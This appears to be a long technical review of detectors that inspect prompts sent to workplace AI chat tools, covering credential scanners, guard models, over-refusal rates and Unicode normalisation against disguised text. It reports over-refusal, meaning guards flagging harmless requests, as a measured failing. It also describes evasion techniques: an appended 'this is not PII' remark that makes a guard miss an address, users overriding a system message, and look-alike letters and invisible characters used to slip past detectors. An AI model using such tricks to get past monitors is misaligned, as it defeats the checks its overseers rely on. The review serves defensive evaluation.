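A string that repeats one character scores 0. If all *n* characters are different, each has a share of 1/*n* and the string scores log₂ *n*, the maximum for its length. A string that uses only *k* different characters cannot score above log₂ *k*, however long it is.

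These limits rule out many real credentials. If a scanner flags strings that score at least 4.5, a string needs at least 23 different characters to qualify, since 2 to the power of 4.5 is about 22.6.

| String | Highest possible entropy |
|---|---|
| 11 characters | 3.46 |
| 20 characters | 4.32 |
| 23 characters | 4.52 |
| Digits only, any length | 3.32 |
| Hexadecimal, any length | 4.00 |
| Base64 without padding, any length | 6.00 |

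A random 20-character key can't reach the threshold, even though it would be very hard to guess. A hexadecimal key of any length can't reach it either, because hexadecimal has only 16 symbols.

Lowering the threshold makes a scanner flag ordinary text. A random 32-character hexadecimal key typically scores about 3.6, while "ThisIsAReallyLongString", an example from Basak and colleagues, scores 4.09, higher than any hexadecimal key can score. Their random 47-character string scores only 4.12. (They print these last two scores the other way round, apparently by mistake.) A scanner can use a separate, lower threshold for hexadecimal strings, but then it flags Git identifiers and file hashes, whose characters are just as varied as those of keys. Basak and colleagues found many Git identifiers among the false alarms.

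The entropy test misses plain-language passwords. "Summer2026!" scores 3.10, and no 11-character password can score above 3.46. This is a serious gap for prompt inspection, since workers reportedly give passwords to AI tools. A detector has to find these passwords from the surrounding words, such as "the admin login is".

Entropy also measures variety rather than secrecy, so the alphabet written out once scores 4.70. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026), an entropy test flagged a constant that lists the characters allowed in web addresses. The Base64 certificate in the support engineer's log would probably set off the same test. A pattern for private keys avoids this error because it looks for the header line that begins a private key, and a certificate has a different header.

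### How scanners perform on code

*SecretBench* (Basak, Neil and colleagues, 2023) is the main benchmark for credential scanners. It contains 97,479 candidate strings that two scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, found in 818 public GitHub repositories. Two researchers inspected every candidate and labelled 15,084 as true secrets, about 4,000 of them distinct. They did not test whether any key worked, so the label also covers expired keys.

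The 2023 comparison of nine scanners used this benchmark. The table shows five of them, with recall counted over distinct secrets.

| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| ggshield (GitGuardian) | 167,046 | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 0.3% | 67% |

None of the nine tools combined high precision with high recall. The comparison also favours Gitleaks and TruffleHog, because the benchmark contains only strings that at least one of them had flagged. All nine have changed since, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

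Recall varies widely by type of secret. Gitleaks found 99% of private keys but only 41% of database and server addresses with embedded logins. TruffleHog found 98% of those addresses but only 17% of passwords. An organisation that judges a scanner by its overall recall may not notice that it misses the type of secret its staff paste most. Passwords make up only 1% of the true secrets in SecretBench, so missing all of them barely lowers a scanner's overall recall.

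Later tests show how much false alarms depend on the text being scanned. *Boundary-Mutation Testing* ran three scanners over 292,527 lines of real code from four projects. The scanner under study had the worst precision on artificial examples but the fewest findings on real code, at 0.034 per thousand lines, compared with 0.208 for Gitleaks and 0.233 for TruffleHog. Much of that gap comes from one project, the source code of the scanner under study. On the other three projects, that scanner reported 10 findings, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27. All 10 were false. Six were the same template for a database address, three were passwords in documentation examples, and the last was the constant mentioned above.

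Credentials are much harder to detect in compressed web code. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) reports that SecretFinder, a scanner that relies on patterns alone, produced 1,402 false alarms on a test set of such code, including build fingerprints and other identifiers that software generates automatically. Scanners that check how the code uses each string raised far fewer false alarms, but they missed keys whose variable names the compression had removed. Server logs and error messages pasted into a chatbot pose both problems, since they are full of machine-generated identifiers and have few helpful labels.

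### Credentials in real conversations

In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) searched real prompts for credentials, starting with 82,843 WildChat conversations in which ChatGPT had written code. Patterns for labels such as "CLIENT_SECRET" matched in 1,380 of them. Many matches were placeholders that ChatGPT had written for the user to fill in, so the researchers trained a classifier to remove them.

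The classifier computes 43 features of the string itself, ignoring the surrounding text, and combines them in a series of decision trees. The two most useful features were the proportion of digits and the entropy. The researchers generated 50,000 realistic keys and 50,000 placeholders to train the classifier, which was right on 99.7% of held-out examples of the same kind.

It did much worse on real conversations:

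| Stage | Conversations left |
|---|---|
| Conversations containing code | 82,843 |
| After pattern matching | 1,380 |
| After placeholder filtering | 209 |
| Real credentials, checked by hand | 111 |
| Credentials supplied by the user | 84 |

Of the 209 conversations that passed the filter, 98 (47%) contained no real credential. One likely reason is that the "real key" half of the training data included UUIDs and hashes, so the classifier learned to keep them. The filter still made manual checking practical by removing 85% of the matches.

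The 84 conversations contained only 34 distinct keys, because some users sent the same prompt repeatedly. About one conversation in a thousand contained a key, far below the rates for personal data. This is probably an underestimate, because a pattern that depends on a label misses a key pasted without one, and the filter may have discarded real passwords that looked like placeholders. The data also dates from April 2023 to May 2024, before people routinely gave chatbots whole configuration files. Khanmohammadi and colleagues could not publish the keys, because some still worked.

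### Language models as a second check

A language model can use the surrounding text to judge whether a string that matches a pattern is a real secret. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) used 761 patterns to find candidate strings, then gave a model each candidate with a 200-character window of the surrounding code and asked whether it was a secret. They tested this on 3,000 strings from SecretBench, half of them true secrets.

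| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples in the prompt | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, several examples | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, several examples | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training on SecretBench | 0.985 |

The untrained Llama model did little better than guessing. After training, it raised 4 false alarms on 1,500 harmless strings and missed 37 of 1,500 secrets. The model is small enough to run on an organisation's own hardware, and each check took about 0.19 seconds on a desktop graphics card. That is slow for a detector, but the model runs only when a pattern has matched, which happened in 1.7% of the WildCode conversations.

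The F1 score of 0.985 applies to source code, and the score for prompts could be considerably lower. Even for code, 0.985 may be too high. Each distinct secret appears almost four times in SecretBench on average, so a random split probably puts copies of the same key in both the training and test data. The model also checks only the candidates that the patterns find, so it can't detect a password that no pattern matches.

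Some of the 37 misses were disagreements about what counts as a secret. SecretBench labels certain Stripe test keys that begin with "pk_test_" as sensitive, but the model classified them as harmless because they are meant to be public. The model also did not flag a login function with the username "user123" and the password "password", and Rahman and colleagues count this as correct because the values lack the randomness of real secrets. That is reasonable for example code, but the same password may well be real in a prompt from an employee who can't log in to a server.

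*Argus* (2025) gives the model more evidence. It first examines the string for placeholders and invalid formats, then the code around it, and finally how the rest of the project refers to it. A prompt filter can use the first two steps, but it rarely has access to the whole project.

### Asking the issuer

A liveness check can tell a live key from a revoked one, which none of these methods can do. The software sends the key to its issuer in a harmless request, such as one for the account name, and records whether the issuer accepts it.

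The check reduces privacy because it uses the credential. The key crosses the network again and may end up in more logs, and the issuer learns that someone else holds it. If the key belongs to a customer or to an employee's private account, the organisation may have no right to use it. If a pattern identifies the wrong issuer, the software sends a working key to an unrelated company. As one of their ethical safeguards, Basak and colleagues did not try any of the keys in SecretBench.

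These checks also cover only some credentials. Each issuer needs its own check, and GitGuardian has seen keys from more than 1,270 providers. It says that 46% of critical credentials have no check, so a team that acts only on confirmed keys would ignore them. GitGuardian has a reason to stress this limitation because it sells detectors for these credentials, but the limitation is real. For example, no outside issuer can confirm the password to a company's internal database.

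Software can sometimes check whether a credential is live without sending it anywhere. A JSON Web Token usually contains its expiry time in readable form. For private keys, software can compute the matching public key and look for it in public logs of website certificates. GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with these logs and found that 4.5% belonged to trusted certificates. About half of those keys had a valid certificate when they leaked.

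Prompt inspection needs liveness checks less than code scanning does. Liveness checks help a team with thousands of old code-scanning alerts decide which keys to replace first. A prompt filter only has to stop keys from being sent. Mistaking an expired key for a live one does the user little harm if the filter redacts the key instead of blocking the prompt, because the model rarely needs the key's actual value.

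## Detecting harmful requests

Detectors for personal data and credentials look for a string and can report where they found it. A harmful request, like the one for Jane Doe's address, often contains no such string, because the harm would come from the answer. Cloudflare therefore checks intent separately from content. Its content checks cover personal data, credentials, source code, customer data and financial information. Its intent checks cover requests for personal data, requests for malicious code, and jailbreaks. Intent matters most when the chat tool can search a company's internal data, because the tool can then return a lot of sensitive data in response to a prompt that contains none.

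A verdict is also hard to justify without a matched string as evidence. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. For the few that explain their verdicts, it compared the explanations with passages that larger models had quoted from the prompts as evidence. The guard with the best explanations had an F1 of 88% for its verdicts on prompts, but its explanations scored only 12% for overlap with the quoted passages. Part of that gap comes from the measure, since a paraphrase shares few words with a quotation even when it refers to the right passage.

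### Wording and intent

A prompt's wording is a poor guide to the user's intent. A support engineer could easily paste in a harmless log line that begins "Out of memory: Kill process" and ends "or sacrifice child", which a Linux server may write when it runs out of memory. Wu and colleagues give "How can I hide mace from airport security" as an example of an unsafe prompt, but it contains no violent verb, and "mace" can also mean a spice.

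Dual-use questions are harder, because the same answer can help a student and an attacker. *PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, tests five guard models on two sets of biology prompts. The models had F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.95 on SOSBench, whose prompts ask for hazardous help fairly directly. They scored between 0.04 and 0.21 on WMDP, a set of exam-style questions about knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The low scores are not clearly failures, because a university might want its students to get answers to most of those questions, though a public chatbot's operator might not.

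Fiction can disguise a request too. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, OpenAI's guard model gpt-oss-safeguard passed crude sexual material because it treated the surrounding comic story as harmless. In another, the model flagged an ordinary question about investment products as unqualified financial advice. Wu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate errors, so the cases don't show how often such errors happen.

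### Keyword lists and small classifiers

A keyword list either matches a prompt or doesn't, so it has no threshold to adjust. It works when harmful requests use blunt words. The list Desai and colleagues tested caught every harmful prompt, but it also flagged half of the safe ones. Adding milder words to catch milder requests causes more false alarms.

A small encoder classifier learns from labelled examples instead. An encoder is a language model that reads a whole text at once and summarises it as a list of numbers, without generating any text. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained one called LeanGuard, with 395 million parameters, on 127,465 labelled conversations. A final layer produces one number for "harmless" and one for "harmful", and the softmax formula turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The score is the probability of "harmful".

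LeanGuard needs only the first 512 tokens of a text to match a guard with a billion parameters on public benchmarks. Na explains that most benchmark texts are short or put the decisive content early. This result is less reassuring for workplace prompts, because a pasted log can easily exceed 512 tokens and the user's question may come after it.

A classifier also catches only the kinds of prompt its labels covered. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which Cloudflare uses, is a small classifier for jailbreaks and injections. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) lists its F1 as 8.5% on AEGIS 2.0, a general set of safe and unsafe prompts on which most general guards score between 77% and 88%. The low score reflects the model's narrower purpose. A plain request for malware is harmful but isn't a jailbreak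 attempt, so an organisation that runs only a jailbreak detector will miss it.

### Guard models with fixed categories

A generative guard model writes its verdict as text. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and adds the category of harm. The categories differ a lot between guards, so one guard may flag a prompt that falls outside another's categories. Google's ShieldGemma covers four: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. Wu and colleagues use nine, including data privacy, cybersecurity, extremism, risks to minors, and careless advice on medicine, law or finance.

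Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", in addition to "safe" and "unsafe". Whoever deploys it must decide whether to treat controversial requests as safe or unsafe, which works like a threshold with only two settings. *RePolicy* (2026), a study of guards for AI agents, and *PGuard* both count them as unsafe.

Software can get a much finer score from the probabilities behind the text. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software reads the two that matter at the point where the verdict comes and computes

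*s* = *P*(unsafe) / (*P*(safe) + *P*(unsafe))

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.11 and "safe" 0.81 for the support engineer's prompt, the prompt's harmful-request score is 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.81), or about 0.12. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses this method and supplies the beginning of the answer, so the model doesn't have to write any of it.

Asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 works much worse than using its token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues compared the two methods on QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with thresholds that let it flag at most 1% of safe text. The model caught 30.6% of unsafe text with token probabilities and 10.0% with stated confidence, which caught nothing on five of the nine test sets. This is probably because a model outputs only a few distinct confidence values, so many safe and unsafe texts share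 the same score and no threshold can separate them.

PGuard adds a small network to the chat model that will answer the prompt. The network takes the model's internal activity as input and returns a probability for each of 29 categories. Each category can have its own threshold, so an organisation could be strict about malware and lenient about medical advice. The added overhead is small, between 0.8% and 2.3% on a model with 122 billion parameters. Only someone who runs the chat model can install PGuard.

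### Models that read a written policy

A trained classifier learns the policy it enforces only from examples that people have labelled, so changing the policy means labelling new examples and retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an alternative, sometimes called policy-as-prompt. The model is given a written policy along with the text to classify, and it writes out its reasoning and a conclusion. A company can then change a definition by editing a paragraph of the policy. OpenAI suggests this approach when harms are new or changing, when the subject needs fine distinctions, or when there are too few examples to train a classifier.

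The results for gpt-oss-safeguard are respectable but not impressive. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models received several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts, the smaller for 43.6%, and GPT-5 with reasoning for 43.2%. The test is severe because a single wrong label fails the whole text. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven independent policies would get all seven right only 48% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model is too slow and expensive to run on everything. The company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal version examines. Even so, safety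 reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some of its launches.

A guard that follows written instructions may also follow instructions in the text it is inspecting. Cloudflare found this with Llama 3 70B, the general model it uses for most topics. If a prompt containing a home address ended with "this is not PII", the model could accept the remark and miss the address. OpenAI has related evidence from chat, not classification. It tested whether user messages could make the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model say a phrase that its system message forbade. The model resisted in 51% of cases, compared with 64% for the model it was derived from.

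Several guards released in 2026 read a policy without writing out any reasoning. One is the 3-billion-parameter Shieldstral, which, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), accepts plain-language policies for text and images. The user asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text promotes violence against a protected group, and the software computes a score from the model's raw outputs for the two answers, as Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains. A policy with many categories needs many questions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applied the policy of the social network Bluesky by calling Shieldstral ten times per post, once for each kind of harm. A post passed if every score was below 0.5. Otherwise, it received the label with the highest score.

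Another design makes the reasoning optional. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes an Alibaba guard that gives its verdict in its first token, so software can act immediately and let the model continue only when someone wants an explanation. The distinction between fixed lists and written policies is also not strict. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* replaced Llama Guard 4's built-in categories with Bluesky's through a setting in the software that runs the model.

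Guards that accept a policy as input don't always follow it. *SingGuard* (2026) measures how often a guard's verdict follows the active policy. A general model with 8 billion parameters did so 64.7% of the time, and SingGuard, which was trained with changing rules, did so 74.2% of the time. Much of the difficulty is in ignoring harms that the policy doesn't mention. If a games company removes violence from its policy, a guard that has learned to treat violence as unsafe may keep flagging it. Long policies add to the problem. *LPG* (2026) describes DynaBench, a test whose examples come with 13.8 rules on average and as many as 91, of which only a few apply. *AdaGuard* (2026), published in October, presents another guard of this type, so developers evidently still consider the problem unsolved.

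### Guards that err in opposite directions

TRACE compares 18 guards on the same 1,993 prompts, in English and Chinese. Three large language models labelled each prompt by majority vote, and 57% were labelled unsafe. The table shows F1 on prompts for nine guards, along with the type of error that Wu and colleagues found more common.

| Guard | F1 | Commoner error |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2% | Neither |
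| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 87.0% | Missed harm |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | Missed harm |
| NemotronGuard 8B | 86.0% | Missed harm |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1% | Missed harm |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 70.5% | False alarms |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5% | Missed harm |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5% | False alarms |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 49.4% | False alarms |

Models with similar F1 scores can make very different errors. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 are four points apart, but an organisation that replaced the older model with the newer one would block fewer safe requests and let more harmful ones through. PolyGuard, from Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1% of safe ones.

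Some of the scores are low enough to raise questions about the test. A filter that flagged every prompt would have a precision of 57% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of about 73%. Llama Guard 4 and both ShieldGemma models had lower F1 scores. The smaller ShieldGemma's recall was higher than its precision, and F1 always lies between the two, so its precision must have been below its F1 of 49.4%. Flagging prompts at random would give a precision of about 57%. A guard with only four categories should mostly miss harm outside them rather than raise false alarms, so something probably went wrong in how the test ran this model.

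The good scores may be slightly too high because a guard can learn to tell the unsafe prompts from the safe ones partly by style. The unsafe prompts come from S-Eval, a collection written for testing, while the safe ones are real prompts from WildChat. Nearly every guard failed on S-Eval's encoded prompts.

Guards are much worse at classifying harm than at detecting it. PolyGuard had the best verdicts of the 18 guards, but its F1 for choosing the right category was 16.6%. The highest category F1 was 62.3%, from gpt-oss-safeguard. This limits the rules an organisation can write, because a rule that denies requests for malware and refers medical questions to a person depends on the category, which even a guard with excellent verdicts may get wrong.

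### Over-refusal and ordinary traffic

Over-refusal means rejecting a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Two test sets, XSTest and OR-Bench, measure how often chat models do this. XSTest consists of short handwritten prompts, many of them safe questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench is much larger and includes harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that language models produced by rewriting harmful requests. The equivalent measure for a guard is the share of safe prompts it flags, which is its false-positive rate on deliberately difficult prompts.

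*PGuard* reports these rates and also the rates on two sets of ordinary prompts, WildChat and Alpaca. A language model wrote the instructions in Alpaca. All figures are the percentage of prompts flagged.

| Guard | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 1.1 | 8.6 | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 3.8 | 8.7 | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 7.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 10.3 |
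| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 12.9 | 7.7 | 0.4 | 13.0 |
| PGuard on Qwen3-8B | 10.1 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 7.4 |

The PGuard row shows the version, out of six, with the best results on the two over-refusal tests. The other five flagged 14% to 18% of XSTest and 11% to 18% of OR-Bench.

The two over-refusal tests rank the guards very differently. WildGuard is the best on XSTest and nearly the worst on OR-Bench. Neither test predicts how often a guard flags real prompts. YuFeng-XGuard flags 0.3% of OR-Bench and 10.3% of WildChat, although OR-Bench is supposed to be harder. Alpaca doesn't predict this either, since every guard in the table flags at least eight times as many WildChat prompts as Alpaca prompts.

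The WildChat figures probably overstate the false alarms. *PGuard* treats the set as benign traffic, but Wu and colleagues used only the WildChat prompts that its creators had labelled safe, which implies that the set also contains unsafe ones. Some of the flagged prompts may well be harmful. Office workers also send different prompts from the public, so a company's own prompts would give a better estimate than any of these sets.

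A guard that flags few prompts may also miss harmful ones. GradSafe, an older method that also uses a model's internal signals, flagged only 1.5% of WildChat, but its F1 on a set of jailbreak prompts from S-Eval was 0.38, while the guards in the table scored between 0.79 and 0.94. The model behind a guard also refuses some prompts itself, so users may experience more refusals than the guard's false-alarm rate suggests.

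### Whether reasoning improves moderation

Many recent guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, on the theory that this helps with ambiguous requests. Researchers disagree about whether it does.

Islam and colleagues make a good case for having a guard reason about a prompt before classifying it. They use a guard called ARBITER, which writes the most plausible innocent reading of a prompt, then the most plausible harmful one, and then weighs them. After training on AEGIS 2.0, it scored 84.2% on prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset it had not trained on, while a small encoder with the same training data scored 79.0%. On AEGIS 2.0 itself, the encoder was slightly ahead, at 87.5% against 87.2%. Reasoning might therefore help most with unfamiliar prompts.

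However, ARBITER is also far larger than the encoder. A non-reasoning guard built on Llama 3.1 and trained on AEGIS 2.0 scored 82.1% on WildGuardMix, which cuts ARBITER's five-point advantage by more than half. Among guards trained on WildGuardMix, WildGuard, which also doesn't reason, nearly matched ARBITER, scoring 88.9% against 89.1% on familiar prompts and the same 81.9% on AEGIS 2.0.

Na ran a better-controlled experiment by training two versions of the same base model on the same data, one to write its reasoning before the verdict and one to give only the verdict. The scores are F1, averaged over three training runs.

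| Base model | With reasoning | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1.24 billion parameters | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5, 220 million parameters | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| LeanGuard, 395 million parameters | – | 82.90 |

Reasoning made no difference to Llama and hurt T5, though Na puts little weight on the T5 result because that model has a separate weakness in writing verdicts. GuardReasoner, a published guard that reasons before giving a verdict, scored 82.05 with about a billion parameters and 82.50 with three billion. LeanGuard did at least as well as both, with roughly a hundredth of the smaller version's computation. These averages give equal weight to judging prompts, judging a model's answers and recognising refusals, so prompt inspection accounts for only a third of each score.

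Na also tested whether the reasoning affects the verdict. When the guard wrote new reasoning several times for the same input, the majority verdict differed from the original in only 5% of cases. A simple classifier that read the guard's internal state measured about the same confidence of harm near the start of the reasoning as at the end. The verdict was therefore mostly fixed before the guard wrote its explanation.

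Chegini and colleagues disagree with Na about accuracy. In their tests, reasoning usually improved it, by as much as 11 percentage points. Training may partly explain the different results. Na trained a separate model for each condition, while Chegini and colleagues seem to have switched reasoning off in a model trained to reason, which would put the version without reasoning at a disadvantage.

On the question that matters more for a filter, the two studies agree. A filter that blocks prompts automatically has to keep false alarms rare. With thresholds that allowed at most 1% of safe text to be flagged, recall was:

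| Study | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chegini and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Na, GuardReasoner and LeanGuard | 10.1% | 44.8% |

Reasoning pushes a model's scores towards 0 and 1, whether its verdict is right or wrong. In one example from Chegini and colleagues, a safe prompt's "unsafe" score rose from 0.09 to 0.99 as the model wrote out its reasoning. Once a mistake scores 0.99, no threshold can remove it without also removing most of the correct detections. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain recovered some recall, raising QwQ-32B's from 21.5% to 40.1% on one set of chatbot prompts, but the model generally still did better without reasoning.

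Reasoning may be useful in training even if it isn't needed for each prompt. Islam and colleagues trained a second guard to reproduce ARBITER's three steps in 32 internal tokens instead of written text. The second guard beat ARBITER in six of nine comparisons and took 0.5 seconds per prompt instead of 9.8. It can also write out its reasoning afterwards on request.

All of these experiments use a fixed notion of harm and mostly short prompts. Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that have several steps, combine rules or require looking something up, which is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. SingGuard scored its 74.2% for following policies in its slow, reasoning mode, but it was compared with a model that lacked its training, so the gain could come from either the reasoning or the training. For a fixed list of harms and automatic blocking, a small classifier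 that gives only a verdict is the better choice. A model that reasons over a written policy makes more sense for the few prompts that a person will review, because the reviewer can read its explanation. The reviewer should check that explanation against the policy, since OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include rules that aren't in the policy.

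## Detecting disguised and encoded text

Obfuscated text has a form that hides its content from a detector but not from the model. It may use an encoding such as Base64, letters from another alphabet that look like Latin ones, or invisible characters between the visible ones. This definition depends on the detector as well as the model, so the same text may no longer count as obfuscated once the detector has the right decoder.

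Disguising text makes guard models less accurate, as TRACE found with encoded prompts. Whether the LLM can read the text matters less for credentials and personal data. A Base64 copy of an access key sent in a prompt has left the organisation either way, and anyone who obtains the provider's logs can decode it in seconds.

### Harm or evidence

Most encoded text is harmless. Certificates are usually in Base64, web addresses write a space as `%20`, and websites serve minified code, with short names and no spaces, so that it loads faster. Russian and Greek contain many letters that look Latin, learners of Chinese write it in Latin letters (pinyin), and some emoji consist of several symbols joined by an invisible character.

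*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, pairs disguised attacks with harmless prompts in the same form. The harmless prompts include a request to decode a Base64 message that reads "Hello World", a question about why web addresses use `%20`, and a request to practise pinyin pronunciation. A detector that scored only the form would treat both prompts in a pair alike.

Harmless encoded text can trigger false alarms. *SkillGate* (2026) tests a scanner for the instruction files that extend coding agents. The scanner flagged an average of 17 out of 1,500 harmless files, and about 13 of the 17 contained Base64 in code examples or documentation.

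There is still a case for treating disguise as a harm in itself, because a filter can't check text it can't decode. *ClawGuard* (2026) does this for commands that AI agents run on a computer. It scores each command for signs of disguise and asks the user to approve any with a medium or high score, partly to catch techniques that its rules don't cover. This makes sense for commands, since an agent seldom has a good reason to run hidden code, but less sense for chat prompts, because people paste in whatever their software produces, including encoded text.

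When filtering prompts, it is better to treat disguised text as evidence of malicious intent, with some forms of disguise counting more than others. A single Cyrillic letter inside an English word has few innocent explanations, so it is stronger evidence than a block of Base64, which has many. Decoding the text also removes much of the reason for suspicion, and if the block turns out to be a certificate, the filter has no reason to hold the prompt.

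According to Wazuh's *Detection classes*, the documentation for a working inspection product, the product handles disguised text differently depending on what it is looking for. When it looks for injections and jailbreaks, it decodes the text, scans it again and counts the disguise itself as a signal. When it looks for secrets, it ignores Base64 that decodes to readable text or a common file type, unless the decoded content contains a credential or a word such as "password" appears beside the block.

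### Normalising characters

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, often has several versions of the same letter, and normalisation reduces them to one. Security software commonly uses a form of normalisation called NFKC, which also replaces stylistic variants with ordinary characters.

| Original text | After NFKC |
|---|---|
| Ａｄｍｉｎ, in full-width letters | Admin |
| ﬁle, with "fi" as one character | file |
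| 10⁹ | 109 |
| "admin" with a Cyrillic "а" | No change |
| "admin" with a zero-width space inside | No change |

The third row shows why the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". NFKC can change the meaning of a prompt, so the software should normalise a copy for the detectors and send the original to the model. It also needs to record where each character in the copy came from so that it can redact the right part of the original.

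Removing invisible characters is a separate step that is harmless in most English text, but some languages need these characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) cites a Persian word that means "a letter" with an invisible non-joiner and "names of" without it. The Sinhala name for Sri Lanka also needs an invisible joiner to display properly. A filter can safely remove these characters from its own copy of the prompt, but it shouldn't count every one of them as a sign of disguise.

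NFKC does not convert the Cyrillic "а" to the Latin "a" because Unicode treats them as different letters. A filter needs a separate table of look-alikes, also called confusables or homoglyphs. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested both methods on a detector of AI-written text. Look-alike letters let 41% of samples evade the detector, with or without NFKC. A look-alike table cut that figure to 2%.

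### Choosing a look-alike table

The best-known table of look-alike characters is in Unicode Technical Standard 39, *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, which uses it to compare names such as usernames and web domains. Software computes a "skeleton" for each name by splitting accented letters into a base letter and an accent, removing invisible characters, replacing every remaining character with a standard look-alike, and splitting accented letters again. (Text that runs from right to left needs extra steps.) Two names are confusable if their skeletons are identical. For example, "paypal" has the same skeleton whether its two a's are Latin or Cyrillic.

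Skeletons work for comparing names, but other detectors shouldn't rely on them. In the standard's example, the digit 1 becomes a lowercase L, so the test card number 4111 1111 1111 1111 would become "4lll llll llll llll", which no pattern for card numbers would match. The blogger paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, also points out that the table is meant for detecting confusable characters, not for rewriting text. One of the 31 characters they treat differently is the long s (ſ), which NFKC changes to "s" and the table changes to "f", so the result depends on which step comes first.

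A short table of likely substitutions can work better than the full one. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested both on documents they had altered in various ways. They cleaned each document by removing zero-width characters, then applying a table of 47 look-alikes, then NFKC. This restored 97% of the documents with added zero-width characters byte for byte. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had also changed characters in the original text.

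Documents with look-alike letters were harder to restore. Only 31% came back exactly, mainly because the short table lacked a Cyrillic letter that looks like a capital I. However, the full Unicode table, which has 1,861 entries that map to basic Latin characters, rewrote 15% of unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the short table. It also increased false alarms on unaltered human writing for four of nine detectors, while the short table increased them for none.

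These were detectors of AI-written text, not prompt filters. Cleaning should restore text just as exactly for a prompt filter, because the restoration depends only on the text. Its effect on accuracy may differ, since detectors of AI writing classify text by style, while prompt filters mostly classify it by content. Cleaning also can't undo changes of wording, and it restored none of the documents in which Shill and Nandi had replaced words with synonyms.

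Their study also shows that cleaning can reduce false alarms. One detector, set to flag 1% of human writing, flagged 98% of it after zero-width characters were added. Cleaning brought the figure back to 1%. An innocent prompt can easily pick up invisible characters from a web page or a word processor, so a classifier that reads uncleaned text may make similar errors.

Developers should clean the text a detector inspects but probably not its training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another study of AI-written text, found that cleaning worked well when the detector was in use, but that cleaning the training data as well was harmful because it removed disguised examples the detector could have learned from. The system replaces look-alike characters, then standardises quotation marks and dashes, removes accents, removes invisible characters and collapses repeated spaces. Removing accents suits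 English better than other languages. In Russian, for example, it turns the letter й into и.

### Mixed alphabets

A simpler sign of disguise is a word that mixes alphabets. Unicode lists the scripts, or writing systems, in which each character is used. If *S*(*c*) is the set of scripts for character *c*, the scripts for a whole word are

*R* = *S*(*c*₁) ∩ *S*(*c*₂) ∩ … ∩ *S*(*c*ₙ)

A word is mixed-script if no single script covers all its characters. In "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а", the "p" belongs to Latin and the "а" to Cyrillic, so no script covers both. Digits and most punctuation count as belonging to every script, so they don't affect the result. Japanese normally combines three scripts, so the standard adds a shared "Japanese" entry to the script sets of their characters to keep ordinary Japanese from counting as mixed.

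A test for mixed alphabets should check each word instead of the whole prompt, because a Russian sentence that mentions an API contains two alphabets. Some legitimate words also mix alphabets. For example, an engineer may write Δt, with a Greek delta and a Latin t, for a time difference.

Normalisation can also create words that mix scripts. Server logs often give times in microseconds, written "µs" with Unicode's micro sign, which belongs to no particular script. NFKC replaces that sign with the Greek letter mu, so "µs" passes the mixed-script test before normalisation and fails it afterwards.

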